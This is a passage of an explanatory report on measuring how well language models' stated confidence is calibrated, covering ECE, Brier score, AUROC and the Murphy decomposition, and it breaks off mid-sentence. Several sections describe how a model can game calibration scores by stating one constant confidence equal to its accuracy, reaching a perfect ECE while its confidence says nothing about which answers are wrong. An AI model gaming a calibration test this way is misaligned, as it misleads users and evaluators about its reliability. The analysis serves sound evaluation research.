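# How calibration scores for language models' stated confidence can be gamed, and how far they can be trusted

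## Stated confidence and how its calibration is tested

A language model's wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. To help users decide which answers to check, a developer can have the model give a probability that each answer is correct. This number is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalised confidence". It takes one more line of output and requires no access to the model's inner workings, which companies often keep private.

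Researchers usually test a model's stated confidence for calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value it uses. Researchers summarize how closely the stated values match these results in a calibration score, which some benchmarks report alongside accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. However, a model can earn a good calibration score even if its confidence values don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

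Calibration testing began with weather forecasts. One day can't show whether a 30% chance of rain was well calibrated, but over many days with that forecast, it should rain on about 30% of them. Glenn Brier published a score for such forecasts in 1950, and language-model papers still report it. Machine learning researchers later applied the test to classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories and give a probability for the category they choose. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same images. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the larger one was more accurate but much too confident. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer designs were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

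*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence alongside its answers to arithmetic questions. Each of the roughly 10,000 training examples paired an answer with the model's success rate on that type of question. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 could give usable confidence numbers when asked, without special training. Results on models from before 2025 are now out of date, but the procedures are still used.

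### Asking for the number

A typical prompt for stated confidence comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The prompt asks for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, each in its own field. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses an adapted version of this prompt and reports that models from several families consistently give high confidence to wrong answers.

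Other tests change the order or length of what the model writes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, requires the model to give an explanation, then its answer, then its confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) requires the letter of a multiple-choice option and the model's confidence as a percentage, with no explanation allowed.

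These choices can change the score substantially. Tian and colleagues asked one version of ChatGPT the same 1,000 science exam questions in several ways. When the model gave one guess and its probability together, its calibration error (defined below) was 0.234. When it gave the guess first and the probability in a second turn, the error rose to 0.340. When it listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the one it rated most likely, the error fell to 0.065. The model is obsolete, but calibration scores probably still depend on the prompt as well as the model.

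Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so they can be asked for their confidence either before the reasoning or after the answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that these two numbers estimate different things. Before the reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so its confidence should match the share of its attempts at that question that would succeed. After the answer, its confidence should match the probability that this particular answer is correct. From here on, stated confidence means the number attached to a particular answer, unless otherwise noted.

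A written number is only one of several signals of a model's confidence. Others include the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question many times, and hedges such as "probably". Terranova and colleagues compared these signals in 23 open models, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages, and found that the written percentages were the worst calibrated. The models were small to medium-sized, so the ranking may not hold for the largest ones.

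### Grading the answer

Evaluators then score each answer as 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). For multiple-choice questions, they only need to compare letters. Free text is harder to score because a correct answer may be worded differently from the reference answer, and an exact string comparison would count it as wrong. Most evaluators therefore have a second language model grade these answers. The SimpleQA grader is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers themselves and disagreed with two of the grades.

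Some tasks have no reference answer to compare with. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asks models to prove research-level results in theoretical computer science. A verifier model judges each proof in three separate runs, and the proof is accepted if it passes at least two. In such a test, "correct" means "accepted by the verifier", so the model's stated confidence has to predict acceptance.

Grading errors distort the calibration score. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer with high confidence looks overconfident. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty, while Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement over the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam at 15.4%. Scoring also requires a rule for responses that state no confidence. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam records these as 100%, so a wrong answer with no stated confidence gets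 the worst possible entry.

### From pairs to scores

This leaves a confidence $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ for each answer $i$ from 1 to $n$. The standard way to plot these pairs is a reliability diagram, which Guo and colleagues trace to work by DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of the same or similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the model is overconfident, and Wei and colleagues found this pattern in the models of 2024, using 15 bins of equal width. Guo and colleagues note that the basic diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or thousands.

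Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number and takes account of bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size, and the best value is zero. Some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and TCSAlgBench, square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which makes large gaps count for more. In early 2025 results on Humanity's Last Exam, which are now out of date, models such as GPT-4o and o1 had errors of 73% to 89% on this version, with accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4%. The errors were this large because the models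 were nearly always sure of their answers, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.7 adds 0.09 if the answer is correct and 0.49 if it is wrong, and lower totals are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee this.

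AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures something else altogether. Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and 0.5 is what random numbers would achieve. Only the order of the values matters, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. (The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is a different quantity. It tracks how accurate a model is on the answers that remain as one discards the least confident ones.)

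### An example with 100 questions

To compare the scores, suppose three models, A, B and C, give the same answers to 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each answer is correct with probability 0.9 if the question is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. The expected number of correct answers is 45 + 15 = 60, so all three models have an expected accuracy of 0.6. They differ only in the confidence they state.

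| | 50 easy questions | 50 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct answers | 45 | 15 |
| Expected wrong answers | 5 | 35 |
| Model A states | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Model B states | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model C states | 0.99 | 0.7 |

Model A reports the true probabilities. Its answers fall into two bins, and at the expected counts the accuracy in each bin equals the stated value:

$$\text{ECE}_A = \tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.9-0.9| + \tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.3-0.3| = 0$$

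In a real run, chance would shift these results slightly. If 43 of the easy answers were correct instead of 45, accuracy in that bin would be 0.86 and ECE would be 0.02, even though nothing is wrong with the model's stated confidence.

For AUROC, 60 correct and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the correct answer is to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question, so the correct answer has the higher confidence. In another 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750 pairs both answers have the same confidence, and these count as half. In the last 75 pairs the order is reversed. The result is

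$$\text{AUROC}_A = \frac{1575 + 375}{2400} \approx 0.81$$

Model A scores below 1 because its stated confidence only separates easy questions from hard ones. It doesn't show which five easy answers will be wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

ECE measures calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual probability of being correct, while AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that stated 0.52 for every correct answer and 0.51 for every wrong one would have perfect discrimination and terrible calibration. Once the scale was explained, a user could still tell which answers to double-check. But a user who needed an actual probability, say to decide whether the risk of error justified a second opinion, would be misled.

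The opposite combination, good calibration with poor discrimination, causes trouble for evaluations. Tian and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ECE "completely fails to capture the confidences' discriminative power". In their own results, for example, going from one guess to four cut ChatGPT's ECE on the science questions by more than two thirds, from 0.234 to 0.065, while their measure of discrimination rose only from 0.744 to 0.763.

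*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with an internal signal and with a signal of consensus in the model's behaviour. The three ECE values were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart statistically. Yet the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy varied far more between its high and low values. The comparison is loose because the pooled ECE figures cover a different set of questions for each signal, but the signals would have seemed equivalent on ECE alone. Several papers from 2026 report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together, among them CALIBER, the multilingual study by Terranova and colleagues, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

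A calibration score tests whether, among answers given the same stated confidence, that confidence matches the share that are correct. It doesn't test how the model grouped its answers by confidence, or whether there is more than one group. A model can therefore improve its score without giving more information about which answers are correct. This report calls that gaming, whether it is deliberate or not.

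Calibration scores can mislead even when nobody has cheated. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a case involving temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant. The fitted constants were large, mostly between 5 and 10, and lowered confidence on all questions alike. Average confidence moved closer to accuracy and ECE fell, but AUROC remained poor.

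Of the eight model configurations in TCSAlgBench's calibration test, the three versions of Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest calibration errors, between 1.7% and 2.5%. They also had the fewest proofs accepted, about 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting had 18.1% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 10.8%. TCSAlgBench cautions that a model would be expected to have a low error if it gave nearly every proof a confidence close to 2%, and that the low errors don't show that a model can pick out the few proofs that pass.

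## Why a constant confidence passes calibration tests

The simplest way to get a low calibration error is to state the same confidence for every answer. Suppose a model states a value $q$ throughout a test on which its accuracy is $a$. However many bins the evaluator has set up, all $n$ answers fall into the same one. That bin has an average confidence of $q$ and an accuracy of $a$, so the formula for ECE reduces to

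$$\text{ECE} = \frac{n}{n}\,|a-q| = |a-q|$$

This is zero when $q$ equals $a$. With only one gap, the squared version of ECE gives the same result.

Model B in the example with 100 questions does exactly this. It states 0.6 for every answer and expects to get 60 of them right, so at the expected counts its ECE is $|0.6-0.6| = 0$. Its AUROC is also easy to work out. All 2,400 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are ties, and each tie counts as half:

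$$\text{AUROC}_B = \frac{0 + 1200}{2400} = 0.5$$

Model A also has an ECE of zero, so the two models score equally well, but model A's confidence is more useful. Suppose a user has time to check 50 of the 100 answers. With model A, the user checks the 50 answers marked 0.3 and finds 35 of the 40 errors. With model B, the user has to pick 50 answers at random and finds about 20 errors.

Finlay and colleagues warn that a model can look well calibrated by stating its average accuracy on the dataset as its confidence in every answer. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, call an ECE of zero with an AUROC of 0.5 a "degenerate case". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to measure discrimination separately. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a constant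 among the confidence methods it compares and reports an ECE of 0.01 for it.

### How a model could know its accuracy

The constant only has to be close to the model's accuracy to pass. A model with an accuracy of 0.6 that always states 0.65 has an ECE of 0.05, which is lower than the 0.065 scored by the best of the three ChatGPT prompts described in the previous section.

The most direct way to choose the constant is from past results. A developer who grades 100 answers to similar questions can estimate the model's accuracy with a standard error of at most 0.05, then write that estimate into the prompt or substitute it for the model's stated confidence. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on an image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that accuracy as the confidence for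 each of 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling, the standard correction, reduced it only to 0.026. The classifier's answers didn't change, so its accuracy stayed at 85.14%. Judged only by accuracy and ECE, the constant would have seemed the best method, although it made the Brier score worse.

Less drastic corrections to stated confidence can have a similar effect. Srey and colleagues trained a small network on graded answers to convert a raw confidence score into a probability of being correct. The conversion cut ECE from 0.341 to 0.033 for the confidence that the open model Gemma-2-9B stated on trivia questions, but left AUROC unchanged at 0.586. The converted scores are better as probabilities, and a user might well prefer them, but they are no better for identifying wrong answers.

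A model could also estimate its accuracy from the look of the test. It could state high confidence on grade-school arithmetic and low confidence on research-level proofs. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it could state 25%, since random guesses will be right about that often. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such questions and kept them private so that they couldn't end up in training data. The 15 models they tested could still see the format, and the prompt gave 25 as the value for a random guess. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence, but they were right much more often than that, so the constant was too low.

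Left to themselves, models don't seem to be very good at hitting their own accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A confidence that hardly moved with difficulty would produce the same pattern, because a model that says 0.8 about everything is too modest on easy questions and too sure on hard ones. (The study did find that reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates.)

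Wang and colleagues report something similar for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after training that rewarded it for calibration. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Mean confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 across eight mathematics benchmarks and 0.51 across eight general ones. Fine-tuning the model on confidence targets before the reward training raised these correlations to 0.96 and 0.73. So a model can learn to vary its mean confidence with its accuracy across benchmarks.

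That skill is useful, but it differs from spotting one's own mistakes. A model could state one constant confidence per benchmark, equal to its accuracy there. Its confidence would then correlate perfectly with its accuracy across benchmarks, and its ECE would be zero on every benchmark, but its AUROC would be 0.5 within each one. Model A is a small example of this, since it would state a constant on a test with only the 50 easy questions.

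The calibration of a single constant also depends on the mix of questions. Model B's ECE is $|0.9-0.6| = 0.3$ on the easy questions alone and $|0.3-0.6| = 0.3$ on the hard ones alone. An evaluator who scored the two halves separately would detect this miscalibration, but only if they knew how to split the questions and the model hadn't adjusted its constant to each half.

### Averaging never raises the error

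So far the constant has only matched an honest model. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves a stronger result. Replacing every confidence in any set of stated confidences with the set's average, $\bar p$, never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes.

The proof for ECE takes one line. Multiplying a bin's gap by the number of answers in the bin turns the averages into sums, so ECE is the total of these sums, each taken without its sign and divided by $n$:

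$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in B_m}(y_i-p_i)\Bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\Bigr| = |a-\bar p|$$

The middle step is the triangle inequality (the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values). The right-hand side is the ECE of a model that always states $\bar p$. The argument holds however the bins are drawn, so it covers both ECE with a bin for each distinct confidence value and the usual version with wider bins.

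The inequality is strict when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, because the two kinds of error cancel when averaged. Suppose model A gets 43 of the easy answers right instead of the expected 45, and 17 of the hard ones instead of 15. Its accuracy is then 0.86 on answers where it stated 0.9 and 0.34 on those where it stated 0.3, so its ECE is 0.04. Its reports average 0.6, and 60 of the 100 answers are correct, so a constant 0.6 has an ECE of zero. Over many runs of this test, ECE would average about 0.04 for model A and about 0.03 for model B, even though model A reports the true probabilities.

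Averaging doesn't help a model that is overconfident throughout. Model C states 0.99 on easy questions and 0.7 on hard ones, for an expected ECE of 0.245 if the outcomes match the expected counts. If it instead stated its average confidence, 0.845, on every question, its accuracy of 0.6 would give the same ECE, $|0.6-0.845| = 0.245$. The theorem shows only that stating the average does no worse than the original reports. To do well, the model still needs an average close to its accuracy.

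One might suspect that the fault lies in ECE, which can jump when the stated values change only slightly. Theorists have proposed calibration measures that change gradually, but Hartline and colleagues show that the theorem holds for two of the best known:

- The smooth calibration error multiplies each difference between confidence and outcome by a weight that depends on the stated confidence, and takes the largest average that any gradually varying weights between −1 and 1 can produce.
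- The distance to calibration is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the stated values to make them perfectly calibrated.

The smooth calibration error is at least $|a-\bar p|$, because it is the largest weighted average, and giving every answer the same weight of 1 or −1 produces $|a-\bar p|$. The distance to calibration has the same lower bound, because perfectly calibrated values must average $a$, and values that average $\bar p$ must shift by at least $|a-\bar p|$ on average to get there. A constant $\bar p$ scores exactly this minimum on both measures.

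Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that the model has a 0.25 and a 0.75 chance of answering correctly. An honest model gives those probabilities as its confidence, while an uninformative one gives 0.5 for both questions. The table adds ECE to their figures for the smooth calibration error.

| Correct answers | Probability | Constant 0.5, either measure | Honest, ECE | Honest, smooth calibration error |
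|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the likelier one | 9/16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Only the less likely one | 1/16 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Expected error | | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.234 |

The constant does no worse than the honest model in any row. The smooth measure makes the gap much smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Hartline and colleagues went on to construct a measure, described in a later section, that doesn't penalize the honest model in this way.

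### When every stated value is different

The honest model's disadvantage is greatest when it never states the same confidence twice. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the true probability of each of $n$ outcomes is drawn at random from between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster always says 0.5, and another reports each true probability exactly.

The first forecaster's ECE is the gap between 0.5 and the share of events that occur. That gap is entirely sampling error and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. It averages about 0.04 with 100 cases and 0.004 with 10,000.

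The honest forecaster's reports are all different, so if each distinct value gets its own bin, every bin holds a single case and has an accuracy of either 0 or 1. A report between 1/3 and 2/3 is at least 1/3 away from both, so the honest forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3, and it averages about 0.48. More data doesn't lower it, because each new case adds a new bin. Yet this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because if it could repeat each report many times, the frequency of outcomes would match the report.

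A constant forecast can beat an honest one even when the constant is wrong. If half the events happen, a forecaster who always says 0.51 is miscalibrated by 0.01, and more data won't remove that error. But 0.01 is far below the honest forecaster's ECE of 1/3. In a large sample, even a forecaster who always said 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.3 and beat the honest one. ECE in this form therefore can't rank forecasters by how well calibrated they are, let alone by how much they know.

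The example is extreme for language models, because they usually state round percentages, which recur often, and evaluators group nearby values into shared bins. With ten bins of equal width, the honest forecaster's reports would fall into just four. Its ECE would average about 0.08 with 100 cases and 0.008 with 10,000, roughly twice the constant's. The constant's advantage remains, as the theorem implies, but it is small on a large test. The greater practical problem is that a model whose confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones can get the same near-perfect score as a model whose confidence separates them well.

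### Calibrated but uninformative

A defender of calibration tests could reply that model B should pass, because its stated confidence is 0.6 and 60% of its answers are correct, which is what calibration means. On this view, the test can't be faulted for not measuring anything besides calibration.

I think this reply is right about the definition, and some users need only calibration. A company that plans to run 10,000 similar questions through model B can expect about 4,000 wrong answers and plan for them. But readers are mistaken if they take a low ECE to mean that the model states lower confidence when it is wrong, which is what most people want from a confidence number.

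DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. They call this forecaster well calibrated but "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the frequency. Similarly, someone who has never used model B learns from its first 0.6 how often it is right, but learns nothing more from the next 99 repetitions.

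DeGroot and Fienberg credit earlier writers with the same observation, including Dawid in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Dawid also gave a reason to keep testing for calibration, by proving that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be well calibrated. Poor calibration is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the forecasts, though a good result doesn't show how much the forecaster knows.

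DeGroot and Fienberg compare well-calibrated forecasters by a second property, refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if a fixed rule, perhaps with some random numbers, could turn A's forecasts into forecasts like B's without any other information. Model A meets this definition relative to model B, because replacing every 0.9 and 0.3 in its reports with 0.6 gives model B's reports. No such rule works in reverse, because a list of 100 identical numbers doesn't show which questions were easy. The constant forecaster ranks last, since every other well-calibrated forecaster is at least as refined. The most refined forecaster only ever says 0 or 1 and is always right, but ECE gives it and the constant forecaster the same perfect score.

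The same distinction affects how researchers test their hypotheses. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* predicted, before collecting results, that the consensus signal would be the best calibrated, as measured by ECE. The prediction failed, even though the consensus signal had much higher resolution than stated confidence.

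## How the Brier score separates calibration from information

Models A and B both have a perfect ECE, but at the expected counts, model A has a Brier score of 0.15 and model B has a Brier score of 0.24. The Brier score is the sum of two parts, one measuring calibration and the other measuring how well the stated values sort right answers from wrong ones. Weather forecasters have computed these parts separately since the 1960s, and most of what is known about doing so comes from them.

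### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a penalty from a stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Stating 0.7 has an expected penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, while stating 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, give the misclassification error as a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Its penalty is 1 if the stated value is on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0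 if it is on the right side. Stating 0.7 for the same answer minimises the expected penalty, but so does stating 0.51 or 1.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Let $p$ be the true probability that an answer is correct and $q$ the confidence the model states. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $q^2$, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

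The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and nothing the model states can change it. Misreporting adds $(q-p)^2$, which is zero only when $q = p$. Stating 0.7 when the truth is 0.3 therefore costs 0.16. (The argument takes the answer as given. Training in which the model also chooses its answer comes later.)

The log score is another strictly proper rule. Its penalty is $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The expected cost of misreporting is the relative entropy between the true and stated probabilities:

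$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The log score penalizes errors at extreme confidence values much more heavily than the Brier score does. Model C states 0.99 on easy questions, where its accuracy is 0.9, and 0.7 on hard ones, where its accuracy is 0.3. These errors raise its average Brier score by 0.008 on the easy questions and 0.16 on the hard ones, so the error on easy questions hardly matters. They raise its average log score by 0.144 and 0.339. A single wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% makes the log score infinite, so evaluators have to cap the stated values before using it on language models.

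### Sorting and labelling

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) explain the two parts of the Brier score with a pair of imaginary rain forecasters. In their example, it rains on every odd day and no even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while the other says 50% every day. Over any even number of days, both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

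Foster and Hart divide forecasting into two tasks. A forecaster sorts days into groups by giving every day in a group the same number, and labels each group by choosing that number. Suppose it rains on every odd day and no even day. The forecaster who always says 50% puts rainy and dry days in a single group but labels it correctly. Someone who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days sorts them perfectly but gets both labels wrong. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.0625, a quarter of the calibrated 50% forecaster's score.

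To put this into a formula, suppose a model uses $K$ different confidence values. It states $q_k$ for $n_k$ of its $n$ answers, and a share $a_k$ of those answers is correct. The average penalty in that group is the same expression as before, with $a_k$ in place of $p$. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}(q_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration score}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,a_k(1-a_k)}_{\text{refinement score}}$$

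This decomposition holds exactly for any set of graded answers, without assumptions about where the outcomes came from. The calibration score uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them. The refinement score averages $a_k(1-a_k)$, the variance of the outcomes within each group. That variance is 0 if a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half are correct.

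In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a version with three parts. The variance of all the outcomes together is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is overall accuracy. By the law of total variance, it equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' accuracies. The refinement score is therefore $a(1-a)$ minus the variance between groups, and

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration score} - \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

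*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes resolution as the variance of recalibrated beliefs, meaning how widely the stated confidences would spread if each were replaced by the accuracy of the answers given with that confidence. If a model states the same confidence for every answer, its resolution is zero. The uncertainty term depends on the model's accuracy and not on its stated confidence, which complicates comparisons between models that differ in accuracy.

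The names vary between papers. Meteorologists usually call the calibration score "reliability", although a low value is good. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses "sharpness" for the refinement score, while other papers use it for resolution.

### The 100 questions again

Model C's confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.4 on the hard ones. Its calibration score is $\tfrac12(0.09^2) + \tfrac12(0.4^2) \approx 0.084$. Its refinement score is $\tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.1) + \tfrac12(0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.15$, the same as model A's, because both models sort the questions into the same two groups.

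| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated on easy and hard questions | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.99 and 0.7 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Calibration score | 0 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Refinement score | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.234 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Log score | 0.468 | 0.673 | 0.710 |

Model C narrowly beats model B on the Brier score, even though its ECE is 0.245 and model B's is zero. It wins because its advantage of 0.09 in refinement outweighs its calibration score of 0.084. Under the log score, model C loses, because its wrong labels add 0.242 to its average penalty, while its better sorting removes only 0.205. Both results are valid. Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that a well-informed forecaster with bad labels may rank above or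 below a less informed one, since the lack of calibration can outweigh the extra information.

Model A, however, beats model B under every strictly proper scoring rule. As the previous section explained, a fixed mapping can turn model A's reports into model B's. Bröcker proves that the original reports then have at least as high a resolution as the converted ones under any proper scoring rule. When neither set of reports can be converted into the other, proper scoring rules can rank even calibrated forecasters differently. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, another proper rule.

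The choice of scoring rule matters because it reflects how users act on the confidence values. *Proper Calibeating* points out that every decision based on forecasts has its own proper scoring rule, and that the calibration score under that rule is the loss from taking the forecasts at face value. Suppose a user keeps answers with a confidence above 0.5, discards the rest, and considers keeping a wrong answer as bad as discarding a right one. With model A, this user keeps the easy answers and discards the hard ones, and can expect 5 + 15 = 20 mistakes. With model B or C, the user keeps all 100 answers and can expect 40 mistakes. Although model C sorts the easy answers from the hard ones, this user gains nothing from the sorting until someone corrects the confidence values.

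### Recalibration changes only the labels

Once the answers are graded, the evaluator can easily correct the stated values by replacing each one with the accuracy at that value. Model C's 0.99 becomes 0.9 and its 0.7 becomes 0.3. Its reports are now identical to model A's, and its Brier score falls from 0.234 to 0.15. The refinement score stays the same because the groups haven't changed.

Foster and Hart show that the refinement score is the lowest Brier score that any relabelling can reach. Model B's only label is already right, so relabelling can't bring its score below 0.24. Zhu and Ebert similarly write, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but can't improve resolution. A careless correction can make the refinement score worse by giving the same label to two groups with different accuracies.

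Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses relabelling to derive the three parts without the algebra above. The evaluator computes Brier scores for the stated values, the relabelled values and a constant equal to overall accuracy. For model C, these scores are 0.234, 0.15 and 0.24. The calibration score is the improvement from relabelling, $0.234 - 0.15 = 0.084$. Resolution is the relabelled values' improvement over the constant, $0.24 - 0.15 = 0.09$, and uncertainty is the constant's score, 0.24. The same subtractions work for the log score and other scoring rules.

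This relabelling happens in hindsight, once the accuracy of each group is known. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can do almost as well in real time, by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions with the same forecast. This improves the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, minus an error that shrinks towards zero as the series grows. The result holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

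A developer would normally fit a language model's new labels to a batch of graded answers and then apply them to later questions. This can go wrong if the questions change. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested the open reasoning model Qwen3-14B on several sets of factual questions. The model had an accuracy of 72.9% and an ECE of 0.178 on TriviaQA, but 6.6% and 0.661 on a verified version of SimpleQA. Labels fitted to the trivia questions would probably leave it badly overconfident on SimpleQA. Relabelling can therefore repair a poor calibration score if the developer has graded answers to similar questions, but it can't supply missing information.

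### What a single Brier score hides

Models B and C have almost the same Brier score, 0.24 and 0.234, but the scores alone don't show that the models need different fixes. Model B needs some way of telling easy questions from hard ones, and model C needs new labels.

In results from Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a much worse Brier score on EntityQuestions (0.455) than on TriviaQA (0.184). Its AUROC was nearly the same on both (0.812 and 0.825, respectively), so it distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Most of the bad score on EntityQuestions came from overconfidence. The calibration term of the Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, which was 0.529 on EntityQuestions, so miscalibration accounts for at least 0.28 of the 0.455.

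A raw Brier score is also hard to read without knowing the model's accuracy. A constant confidence of 0.066 on a test with an accuracy of 6.6% has a Brier score of about 0.062, much better than model A's 0.15, though it contains no information about individual answers. The Brier skill score deals with this by comparing a model with a constant equal to its accuracy:

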